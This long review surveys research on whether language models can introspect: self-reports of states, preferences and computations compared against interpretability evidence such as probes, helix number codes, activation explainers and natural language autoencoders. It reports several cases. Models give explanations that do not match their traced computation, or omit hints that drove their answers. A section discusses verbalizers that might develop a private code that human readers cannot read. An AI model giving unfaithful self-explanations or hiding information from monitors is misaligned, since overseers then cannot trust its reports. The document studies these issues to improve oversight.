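Some directions were much easier than others. Llama-3.1-8B did best with a direction that the researchers found by training a probe to separate moral from immoral sentences. It also did better on the early principal components, the directions that account for the most variation in activations, than on later ones. Its accuracy improved with more examples but stayed well below what an ideal observer with access to the activations could achieve. Li and colleagues conclude that models can monitor only a small part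 of their activation space, and they call that part the metacognitive space.

Lindsey and Singh and colleagues both object that the model may never read its own activations. If the labels roughly follow whether a sentence describes something immoral, the model can learn to identify immoral sentences instead, which is an ordinary classification task that a person with the same examples could also do.

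Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they trained simple classifiers on the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. These predicted the labels for the principal components at least as well as the model did. Second, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe, which produced a direction with no clear meaning. The direction still gave every sentence a definite score, so a model that could read its activations along it should have been able to learn the labels. But the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label.

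Li and colleagues could reply that their theory predicts this failure, since they claim that models can report only some directions and do best with meaningful ones. The shuffled direction may lie outside the metacognitive space. Even then, their experiment provides little positive evidence, because the model succeeds only where the labels can be predicted from the text, which we would also expect if it had no access to its activations.

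Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured something closer to strength. They gave models false evidence, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured how strongly the activations favoured Paris and Rome across the layers. The models learned from examples to predict these strengths, sorted into three levels. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in this study. Classifiers given only the input vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the levels as well as the models did, or better, without seeing the false evidence. The strengths may depend on simple facts such as how common each name is.

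Li and colleagues also asked models to control their activations along a chosen direction, and the models had some success even when the researchers supplied the words of the reply. Aoki and colleagues object that a model told to imitate the "moral" examples may plan a moral sentence, and that the plan could affect its activations whatever words the researchers then insert. They therefore used a neutral sentence and an unexplained score in their own experiment. They compared feedback that rewarded opposite ends of a direction, and found a significant difference in 45 of 120 combinations of model, layer, dataset and measure. More than half of these came from the sentiment dataset, and 19 came from one model, Qwen3-8B. Aoki and colleagues stress that their task is so demanding that failure doesn't rule out the ability, although success would be good evidence for it.

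### Rating a state from 0 to 9

Psychologists often ask people to rate their feelings on a scale. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, did this with models in 40 ten-turn conversations about everyday topics. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9. Separately, they trained a probe to measure how far the activations lay along a direction running from sad to happy. They did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity.

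The models gave the same few digits again and again. To get a finer measure, Martorell and Bianchi averaged the digits according to their probabilities:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

A model that gives a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 would have an average rating of 7.4, although it would usually answer "7".

In the first version of the study, Llama-3.2-3B's ratings correlated with probe readings taken before the question, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.76. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction also moved the ratings as expected. Martorell and Bianchi concluded that ratings could be useful for tracking a model's internal states, and that for some states they became more accurate in larger models.

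A revised version reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that asking the question changes the state, and that the ratings mostly follow the state after the question and have little relation to the state before it. The ratings are also not very specific to the state being asked about. In six of seven models, the average rating was more strongly associated with the best of the other three probes than with the probe for that state. The models' ratings of themselves were also related to their ratings of the user's state, in some cases almost as closely as to their ratings of "the assistant", which is arguably the model itself. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, were no better at tracking the right state.

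Both versions compared ratings with the state before the question, so they differ in their results as well as their interpretations. Two quantities that drift over a conversation can correlate even if neither depends on the other, which might explain some of the earlier correlation. In the revised version, changing the activations still changes the ratings, so Martorell and Bianchi accept that internal states affect the ratings. But they now advise against using a self-report to measure a state unless someone has shown that the report tracks the state before the question.

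The problem with timing also occurs in people. A woman who is absorbed in a book may become less absorbed when someone asks how absorbed she is. An experimenter can only guess how absorbed she was before the question, but with a model, the experimenter can run the same conversation without the question and measure the difference.

### The missing test for coding schemes

Neurofeedback requires a model to track a direction in activation space that the experimenter chooses, but it doesn't test whether the model can report format, because the model's labels don't describe the direction. In a rotated but equivalent model, with the chosen direction rotated too, every sentence would get the same score and the same label. A model could therefore label every sentence correctly without being able to say anything about its coordinates, or about whether it represents morality as a scale, a set of categories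 or something else.

The injection experiments change the concept, the strength or the place, and the model answers with "yes", a word or a sentence number. To test reports of the coding scheme, an experimenter would have to keep the concept, strength and place the same and change only the code. They could adapt Hahami and colleagues' comparison by injecting the same concept into two sentences, using a different code in each, swapping the codes between trials, and asking the model which sentence contains a particular code. The model would have to describe the difference between the sentences correctly, not just notice it.

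None of these studies included such a test. Their untrained models sometimes reported that an activation was unusual, and one could apparently tell which of two injections was stronger, but none correctly reported its own coding scheme.

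## Models' explanations checked against their computations

For a few simple tasks, researchers have traced a model's computation closely enough to compare it with the model's explanation. In the best-known case, from 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered "95" without writing any working, so the whole calculation took place in its activations.

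### How Claude added 36 and 59

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used two paths at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out the last digit exactly. On the first path, features for numbers of about the right size led to a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature that responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

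The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers had traced a different one in the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. Adults may make a similar mistake when they say they remembered an answer that they had reached by counting quickly.

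An observer who knew nothing about Claude would probably have guessed that it carried the 1, so the explanation would also fail Nisbett and Wilson's test.

Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so the untraced part could include a carrying step. But the traced features do affect answers. In another prompt that used the feature for 6 and 9, the researchers replaced it with one for two numbers ending in 9, and the last digit of the model's answer changed from 5 to 8. The question is also ambiguous. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" usually wants to see a valid method, and the model may have been giving one. If so, its answer is less of a failure, but it still isn't evidence of how the model did the sum.

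Even an accurate description of the steps would not have revealed the format of Claude's representations. Claude could have truthfully said that it estimated the answer's size and worked out the last digit separately, whether it stored the ten digits as ten unrelated codes or as positions on a circle.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied the format itself in three open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked at how the models' activations changed from one number to the next. Part of the activation changed steadily as the numbers grew. Other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They combined these patterns, and a slower one that repeats every 100 numbers, into one formula:

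B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

activation for a ≈ C × B(a)

Here a is the number. The first term moves along a straight line as a increases. Each pair of cosine and sine terms gives a position that goes once around a circle each time a increases by T. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and this code combines one line with four circles. The matrix C specifies where the line and the circles lie in the model's activations.

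The circle with period 10 is enough to find the last digit of 36 + 59. Each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees. The circle ignores tens, so 36 is in the same place as 6, at 6 × 36 = 216 degrees, and 59 is in the same place as 9, at 324 degrees. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees. Subtracting a full turn of 360 leaves 180 degrees, the position of 5.

A network stores coordinates instead of angles, but it could get the same result from two standard identities:

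cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The coordinates of 6 are about (−0.81, −0.59) and those of 9 are about (0.81, −0.59). Putting them into the identities gives approximately (−1, 0), which is again the position of 5.

The circle with period 10 can't distinguish 5 from 15 or 95, so the model needs the line or the circle with period 100 to tell them apart. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, so a little noise could turn 95 into 96, whereas neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10. The combination resembles Claude's two paths, one rough and one exact, but Kantamneni and Tegmark did not study Claude, which may represent numbers differently.

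To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activation for the wrong number with an activation for the right one. Using the full original activation raised the score of the correct answer by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Using only the activation calculated from the helix formula raised it by 7.21, and using one calculated from powers of the number (a, a², a³ and so on) raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no relevant effect, so the result depends on the order of the numbers around the helix, not just on the formula's flexibility.

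Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses identities like the ones above to turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum, but they couldn't isolate that step. On three of five other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general statistical summary of the activations, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes another curved code, besides those for arithmetic and the weekdays. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line of text as a position on a curve. Attention heads twist this curve to help the model estimate how much room is left on the line. Each of the features involved responds to one stretch of the curve, much as a place cell responds to one part of an animal's surroundings, so the same code can be described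 as a continuous curve or as a family of features. Claude's feature for numbers ending in 6 might likewise be one segment of a circle.

### What a correct report would contain

A correct report of GPT-J's coding scheme would be something like "I represent numbers from 0 to 99 by their position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers." A report of location would add where each step happens. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two numbers to the end of the prompt, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. A report of exact coordinates would have to give the entries of C.

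A model trained on text from 2025 or later could produce all but the last of these by repeating Kantamneni and Tegmark's paper. The report would be true if the model's own code happened to be similar to the one the paper describes.

The repeated report could also be false. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that some models, such as Gemma-2-9B, split numbers into single digits and must need additional steps to combine them. Similarly, a newer Claude model might say it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths because Anthropic published that finding about an older one. This answer would be no better as evidence of introspection than the one about carrying the 1, though it would sound better informed.

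### An encoding that no paper describes

Experimenters could remove this route by creating a new encoding after the model has finished its ordinary training. Suppose they invent a week of seven days with nonsense names and train two copies of the model to say which day follows which. During this training, they also penalise activations that stray from a circle in the first copy and from seven unrelated directions in the second. No text in the training describes either arrangement. Once both copies answer questions about the new week equally well, they ask each one whether it encodes the days as a circle or as separate items.

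Both copies might say "circle" because weeks repeat, which makes the word an easy guess. So the experimenters would have to test many pairs and compare how often each kind of copy chose it. If copies with a circle chose "circle" more often than copies with separate codes, I(R; F | C, X) would be greater than zero, and the reports would also describe the format they carry information about.

Singh and colleagues express part of this requirement in similar notation. I(t; y) should be low and I(h; y) should be high, where t is the text the model reads, h is its internal state and y is the correct label. The invented week meets this condition because both copies get the same question and only their activations differ.

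The two copies would have to give the same answers to questions about the week but not respond identically to every prompt, because copies that did would also give identical reports, whatever their codes. Training could also create a false success through causal bypassing, if it produced the circle and separately made the copy more likely to say "circle". *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) recommends interventions that could lead to an accurate report only through the state they create. The experimenters could take a trained copy, move its days from the circle to separate directions, and leave the parts that produce its reports unchanged. If the copy's description of its code depended on the code, the description should then change too.

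### Preferences created after training

Researchers have used the same strategy of creating something new after training, though with preferences instead of codes. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The options in each pair differed on five attributes, and each character had a random weight from −100 to 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher total:

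total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight, and each x is the option's value on that attribute, adjusted to a common scale. If Macbeth had a weight of 60 for floor area and −80 for ceiling height, he would prefer large condos with low ceilings. The models received 50 choices by each character but never the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated the weights behind them with logistic regression, which measures how much each factor affects a choice. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 and 0.87, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, the models were told to imagine the same kind of choice and state how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reported weights correlated with the weights estimated from their choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

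Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Before fine-tuning, the models' reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the new weights. The fine-tuned models also couldn't have inferred the weights from choices they had just written, because the conversations in which they gave their reports contained no choices.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This last result is harder to interpret because the models presumably relied on common ideas about what people like, and the training may have made them better at expressing those ideas as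 numbers.

### Could an outsider do as well?

Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights from the models' choices and judged the reports against the result. If an outsider could infer the weights from choices just as accurately, with no more computation, the reports wouldn't count as introspection as Song and colleagues define it. Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the reports with the guesses of an observer who had seen some of the model's choices. Their comparison with the original models rules out only the possibility that an observer could match the reports using general knowledge.

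Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau repeated the experiment on open models in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), and their results strengthen the objection. They estimated a character's weights from only 16 decisions, using the probability the model gave to each option. For their most accurate model, these estimates correlated at 0.92 with the intended weights. The reported weights, averaged over 24 self-reports, correlated at 0.83 with the estimates. Each decision takes one token, while each report takes a list of numbers. An outsider who could see the probabilities would therefore do better to watch the model choose than to ask it for the weights.

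The reports could still be evidence about how self-reports arise, even if they have no practical advantage. But Plunkett and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models were introspecting. The fine-tuning might have taught a model to choose low ceilings and, as a side effect, to say that it likes low ceilings, without any connection between the two.

The reports also don't reveal the format of the model's representations, just as people's reports about choosing a home didn't reveal theirs. A model could give the same report whether it stored a weight of −80 for ceiling height as a direction in its activations or as a change spread over many parameters.

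### When accurate reports appear

Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for a connection between choosing and reporting. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family only on choices, not reports. They used adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed.

In the largest model, Qwen3-32B, accurate choices appeared long before accurate reports:

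| Training step | Choices and intended weights | Reports and weights estimated from choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The smaller models learned to choose well, but their reports never became accurate. In the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, the correlation between reports and choices became negative, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why.

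The researchers removed the adapter's layers one group at a time to find out what had changed between the two steps. In the later, accurate version, the loss of preferences showed up five or six layers earlier in the network. This suggests training had moved the preferences to earlier layers. Perhaps the model already had a mechanism for putting information into words, and that mechanism could use a preference only if it was available early enough.

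They tested this idea on Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report accurately when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. Training only late layers didn't help, so the improvement did not come just from training fewer weights. In Google's Gemma-4-31B, a version that reported accurately also stored its preferences in early layers, but accurate reports did not lag behind accurate choices during training.

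An experimenter could therefore use the accuracy of a model's reports as a clue to where the model stores its preferences, although the reports describe only how much weight it gives to ceiling height.

### Testing for a shared mechanism

If a model's report depends on the preference that guides its choices, the same parts of the network should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models to test this. In each pair, they trained a small adapter on the same new character, adding it to the step-1,000 version for one model and the step-3,000 version for the other. Both models chose well, but only the one built on the step-3,000 version reported accurately.

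They then estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting. They compared the two lists of scores using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the lists are unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. Layer 38 was the most important layer for reporting in both groups. For choosing, the most important was layer 38 in the accurate models and layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

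These scores are approximations, so the researchers also switched parts of the adapters on and off. They kept only the matrices that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The results make it less likely that the accurate models learned to choose and to report in two unrelated ways. But the accurate and inaccurate models were also built on different versions of Qwen, which could differ in other ways. Within a single version, the similarity score correlated only weakly (0.20) with how accurately the model reported on each character. The two groups' scores also overlap, so the method can't reliably show whether an individual model's report is based on the preference it describes. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model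 with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are true but come from a separate mechanism.

### What would count against a self-explanation

Evidence from inside a network can be as misleading as a model's fluent answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied a case where the cause of an answer was known. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. Reading this made three of the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, they mentioned the expert in at most 6.4% of cases.

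The expert's opinion could have affected a model's explanation without being mentioned in it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for an effect inside the network and proposed a control for each common kind of evidence. Each control keeps as much of the procedure as possible but removes the identity of the supposed cause.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cause | Another possible explanation | Control |
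|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Use other components of the same kind and general importance |
| Copying activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations would change it | Copy activations from a prompt that names a different option |
| A direction that identifies the cause also affects the explanation | The method would find an effective direction anyway | Fit a direction to scrambled labels |

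The evidence counts only to the extent that the real intervention has a larger effect than the control:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

In one test, copying activations from the answer shifted the model's predictions by 0.194. Copying them from a prompt in which the expert favoured a different option shifted the predictions by 0.189. Almost none of the effect therefore depended on which option the expert had named.

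Scrambled labels exposed a problem that comparison with a random direction had missed. In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that identified the expert's choice very accurately. Removing it had a clear but tiny effect on the explanation, and removing a random direction with typical geometry had less. But removing a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and Eftekharizadeh's preset standard allowed less than half.

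A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one of two interventions. However, the real intervention changed its activations about three times as much as one control and twelve times as much as the other, so the size of the change could explain the result. The experiment also couldn't separate the effect of which option the expert named from the effect of whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

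Atkinson and colleagues' test would benefit from a similar control. They switched whole matrices on and off, which shows that choosing and reporting share parts of the network. A more specific test would reverse one preference, such as Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings, and check that his choices and the model's report both reverse. It would also check that an equally large change to something else affects neither.

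Suppose a model says that it found the last digit of 36 + 59 by adding positions on a circle. One claim to test is that the model uses such a circle. This claim would be doubtful if moving the positions of 6 and 9 didn't change the last digit, or if positions fitted to shuffled numbers changed it just as much. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix passed a shuffling control of this kind, because the version with randomly ordered numbers had no relevant effect.

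The second claim is that the model says "circle" because of its code. Experimenters could test this by replacing the circle with ten separate codes. The evidence would fail if the model still said "circle", or if it changed its description just as often after equally large changes that left the circle intact. A model that had learned about the circle from a published paper could pass the tests of the first claim and fail these. Eftekharizadeh stresses that failure would not rule out a link between the code and the description, because the link might run through a part of the network that the experimenters hadn't changed.

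## Training models to describe activations

Ordinary training doesn't reward a language model for describing its own activations correctly. If that is why models don't report format, extra training might connect their reports to their representations, much as Shakey's engineers could have connected its programs to its speech. Several groups have trained models to describe activations, but mostly their content rather than their format.

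### Models that explain their own features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the neurofeedback experiments, fine-tuned models to answer three kinds of question. One was what a direction in the activations stands for. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large set of features. Another model had labeled each feature after looking at texts where it was active. The researchers inserted the feature's direction into the prompt in place of a word and trained the model being fine-tuned to produce the label. For a feature active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer would be "city names".

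Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe features it had not seen during training. A judge model compared its descriptions with the reference labels and gave them an average score of 76.2 out of 100. An untrained copy scored 40.1, even when the researchers counted only the best of its five attempts.

For the second kind of question, the explainer had to predict how replacing some of a model's activations would affect its answer. A model that reads "Paris is the capital of" should answer "France". Li and colleagues replaced some of its activations with ones from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, for instance to "Italy". For the third kind, they added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict what the model would answer without the hint.

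They compared models explaining themselves with models explaining each other. The table shows how often the explainer's prediction was exactly right.

| Model explained | Change to predict | Same model explains | Other model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Activations replaced | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hint removed | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Activations replaced | 48.6% | 41.7% |
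| Llama-3.1-8B | Hint removed | 63.8% | 56.7% |

The term "same model" is slightly loose, because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the original model it explains.

None of the three tasks required the model to describe the coding scheme. The label "city names" is equally correct whether the network arranges cities on a map-like surface or gives each one an unrelated code. In a side experiment on location, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a text and an activation and trained it to identify which word and which group of layers the activation belonged to. It was right 98.7% of the time.

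That is a trained report of location, which is part of grade 3. It names a part of the network, which none of the injection experiments required. But the researchers put the activation into the model's prompt, which is more like showing a woman a scan of her brain than asking her what she notices. They also don't report whether a different model could learn the task equally well.

### The shared-coordinates objection

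Singh and colleagues object that a model may explain itself better only because the explainer and the target share coordinates. Suppose the target's activation for Tuesday is (3, 4), and another model's is (−4, 3). A copy of the target already treats (3, 4) as Tuesday. The other model must first learn the target's coordinates, so it will do worse with the same training even if self-knowledge plays no part.

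The results for feature descriptions support this objection. Li and colleagues measured how similar each explainer's activations were to those of the target, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the explainers only on single features but also tested them on whole activations. The scores measure how well another model could use the descriptions to predict where an activation pattern would be strong.

| Explainer | Similarity to target's activations | Score on whole activations |
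|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with learned translation | 21.5% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 21.1 |

Llama-3-8B, a separate model, did almost as well as the target itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 12.6 when it started with a random translation between the two models' coordinates, but 33.8 when the researchers first trained the translation to match the models' activations.

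Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, went further and reused one model's explainer for another model. They trained Google's Gemma models to describe features, then connected smaller Gemma models to the largest one's explainer through a simple adapter:

A(x) = Wx + b

Meng and colleagues trained the adapter on pairs of activations from two models reading the same ordinary text, without showing it any feature descriptions. Adding a feature's direction v to an activation changes the adapter's output by Wv, so Wv is the translated direction. They report that the explainer could then describe features from the other models. These models all belong to one family and tokenize text the same way, so translation may be harder between less similar models.

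The objection explains less of the advantage in the other two tasks. When Li and colleagues withheld the activation from Qwen3-8B's explainer, it still predicted 59.9% of the replacement results, more than Llama did with the activation (54.1%). The questions about hints included no activation, yet the advantage was largest there.

A likely reason is that the explainer started as a copy of the target and so tends to give the same answers. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen would say without the hint by generating its own answer. This does link the model's report to its processing, but it wouldn't count as introspection by Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider could delete the hint and run Qwen again with about the same amount of computation.

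A cleaner test would use a rotated copy of the model, which has the same knowledge and gives the same answers but uses different coordinates. If the rotated copy learned to describe the original's features as slowly as an unrelated model does, shared coordinates would account for the original's advantage. None of these studies included this test.

### From questions to free descriptions

An Activation Oracle is a copy of a model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction had said, and on predicting the words just before or after an activation (Denamganaï, 2026, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*). A user could ask an oracle whether a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle, but this training wouldn't have taught it how to tell, so it might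 say yes only because weeks repeat.

Natural language autoencoders avoid this risk by not asking a specific question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, which already uses them to audit its models. The system has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description. The activation reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

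error = ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, AV is the verbalizer and AR is the reconstructor. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error. Training doesn't require a correct description of the activation, because the error is measured against the activation itself.

The researchers measured fidelity by comparing the error with that of a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation:

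fidelity = 1 − error / error from guessing the average

The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always guessing the average.

The descriptions contain information that the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's description mentioned rabbits before Claude had written the line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. When the added difference was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". However, the change worked only about half the time.

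But the descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false.

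The setup also steers the verbalizer towards content rather than format from the start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompt it to describe the "semantic content" of the vector. Before the main training, they train it on summaries by another Claude model, which cover a text's topics, its style and what is likely to come next. They scale every activation to the same length, so the verbalizer cannot report overall strength. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8). They acknowledge that their method can't currently provide insight into the geometry of representations.

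### Why reconstruction doesn't require a description of the code

The prompt alone may not keep statements about format out of the descriptions. The reward depends on the reconstruction, so training would reinforce such statements if they improved it.

Most facts about the coding scheme wouldn't help the reconstructor. If the verbalizer receives the activation for Tuesday and writes "Tuesday", the reconstructor can turn the word back into roughly the right activation because it started as a copy of the same model. It can do this even if the text doesn't mention that the days lie on a circle. Similarly, someone who emails a photo doesn't have to explain the file format if the recipient's computer can already open it.

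The code for Tuesday stays the same throughout training. A sentence about the circle would be equally true of every Tuesday activation, so it would not help the reconstructor tell them apart. The verbalizer also receives only one activation at a time, while the circle is a relation among the activations for all seven days. Its weights might contain information about the other days, but training does not reward including that information in the description.

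The incentive would be different if a model used several codes for the same content. Bogdan and Lindsey found that Qwen stores "Alice is tall" in one code at the words about Alice and in another at the words about Bob. If the verbalizer wrote only "Alice is tall" for both, the reconstructor would have to produce the same activation for both and would get at least one wrong. Training would therefore reward the verbalizer for marking the difference, which it could do by writing "the previous character is tall". That phrase sounds like a statement about content, even though it helps the reconstructor choose the code.

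Descriptions can reveal something about the code without stating it. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations for three words and asked a verbalizer to describe the result. With capital cities, for example, the calculation could be:

Paris − France + Italy ≈ Rome

Across many kinds of word pair, the description included the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time when the activations came from the words' own positions. It almost never contained the subtracted word. The result also held when counting only cases where the third word's activation alone had never led the verbalizer to mention the answer.

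This suggests that the model represents the relation between a country and its capital by roughly the same step in its activation space. But the verbalizer wrote only "Rome". Blasi Núñez and colleagues supplied the arithmetic, and they or the reader inferred how the model encodes the relation.

### The risk of a private code

The verbalizer could also pass on information about format in a way that people can't read. For instance, it might use "large" for one code and "big" for another, and the reconstructor could learn the difference while a human reader saw two synonyms. In early experiments without the introductory training on summaries, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems came to produce garbled text even as their reconstructions improved.

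Denamganaï analyses this problem using ideas from emergent communication, the study of how artificial agents develop signals. In one common game, a speaker sees an object and sends a message, and a listener tries to reconstruct the object from the message. Here the verbalizer is the speaker and the reconstructor is the listener. To succeed, they must agree on what the messages mean, but they don't have to use words with their ordinary meanings.

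Suppose the verbalizer swaps the words "circle" and "list" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ stands for the swap and σ⁻¹ for its reverse, then:

AR(σ⁻¹(σ(AV(h)))) = AR(AV(h))

The reconstruction is exactly as good as before, but a human reader would now mistake every description of a circle for one of a list. Denamganaï proves that any reversible change of wording leaves the reconstruction equally good. The proof has the same structure as the one for rotating a model's residual stream, where one part of the network undoes what another has done. So even if a verbalizer wrote that the days lie on a circle, a high fidelity score would not show that this was true.

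The trained systems seem to use mostly ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and fidelity dropped only slightly. Denamganaï had an outside model reword descriptions and measured the damage on a scale where 1 is as bad as using a description of a different activation. The median damage was 0.021. Shuffling the words caused more damage, 0.152, but shuffling also makes ordinary English harder to understand.

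About 5% of the rewordings were exceptions, causing damage above 0.25 although a judge model had classified them as keeping the meaning. One of the two systems in the study also showed signs of a private convention, since its own reconstructor worked better on its descriptions than an outside one did in one version of the test. Neither result shows what the extra information was or whether it was related to format.

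The bigger weakness was a lack of precision. For each conversation, Denamganaï paired a true statement with similar false ones, for instance by changing a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. Another language model then had to pick the true statement using only the verbalizer's description. Some statements look true without any evidence, so the study also measured how well the reader did with a description of the wrong conversation:

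gain = (score − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12%. For Gemma-3-12B, the gain was about 25%. A reader with the conversation itself gained almost 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from, where the gain for Qwen was 73%. They conveyed the topic but lost most of the details that distinguished a true statement from a similar false one.

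Claims about format often depend on such details. Gupta and colleagues distinguish a continuous ring from seven separate states, a distinction at least as fine as the one between two kinds of adventure. A verbalizer's description could mention a circle and still not capture that distinction.

Another experiment by Denamganaï shows that information can be present in an activation without appearing in the description. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions that contained hints. A simple probe could often detect from an activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The experiment was about the causes of answers rather than coding schemes, but its result makes it risky to assume that a verbalizer will mention everything a probe can detect.

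### What words cannot carry

Some information may be missing from a description because no suitable words exist for it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call the internal structures that carry such distinctions xeno-representations. Researchers might be able to locate one, measure when it is active and alter it to change the model's behaviour, but still be unable to say what it represents.

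A missing concept is different from a missing word. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, but an English speaker can still see the difference and describe it in a phrase. A xeno-representation, by contrast, would be hard to explain even at length.

Part of their argument is that some properties of a network would have no finite description if the network had infinitely many possible states. Each subset of those states would correspond to a property, namely belonging to that subset. All finite descriptions could be put in a numbered list, starting with the shortest, but Cantor proved that no such list can include every subset of an infinite set.

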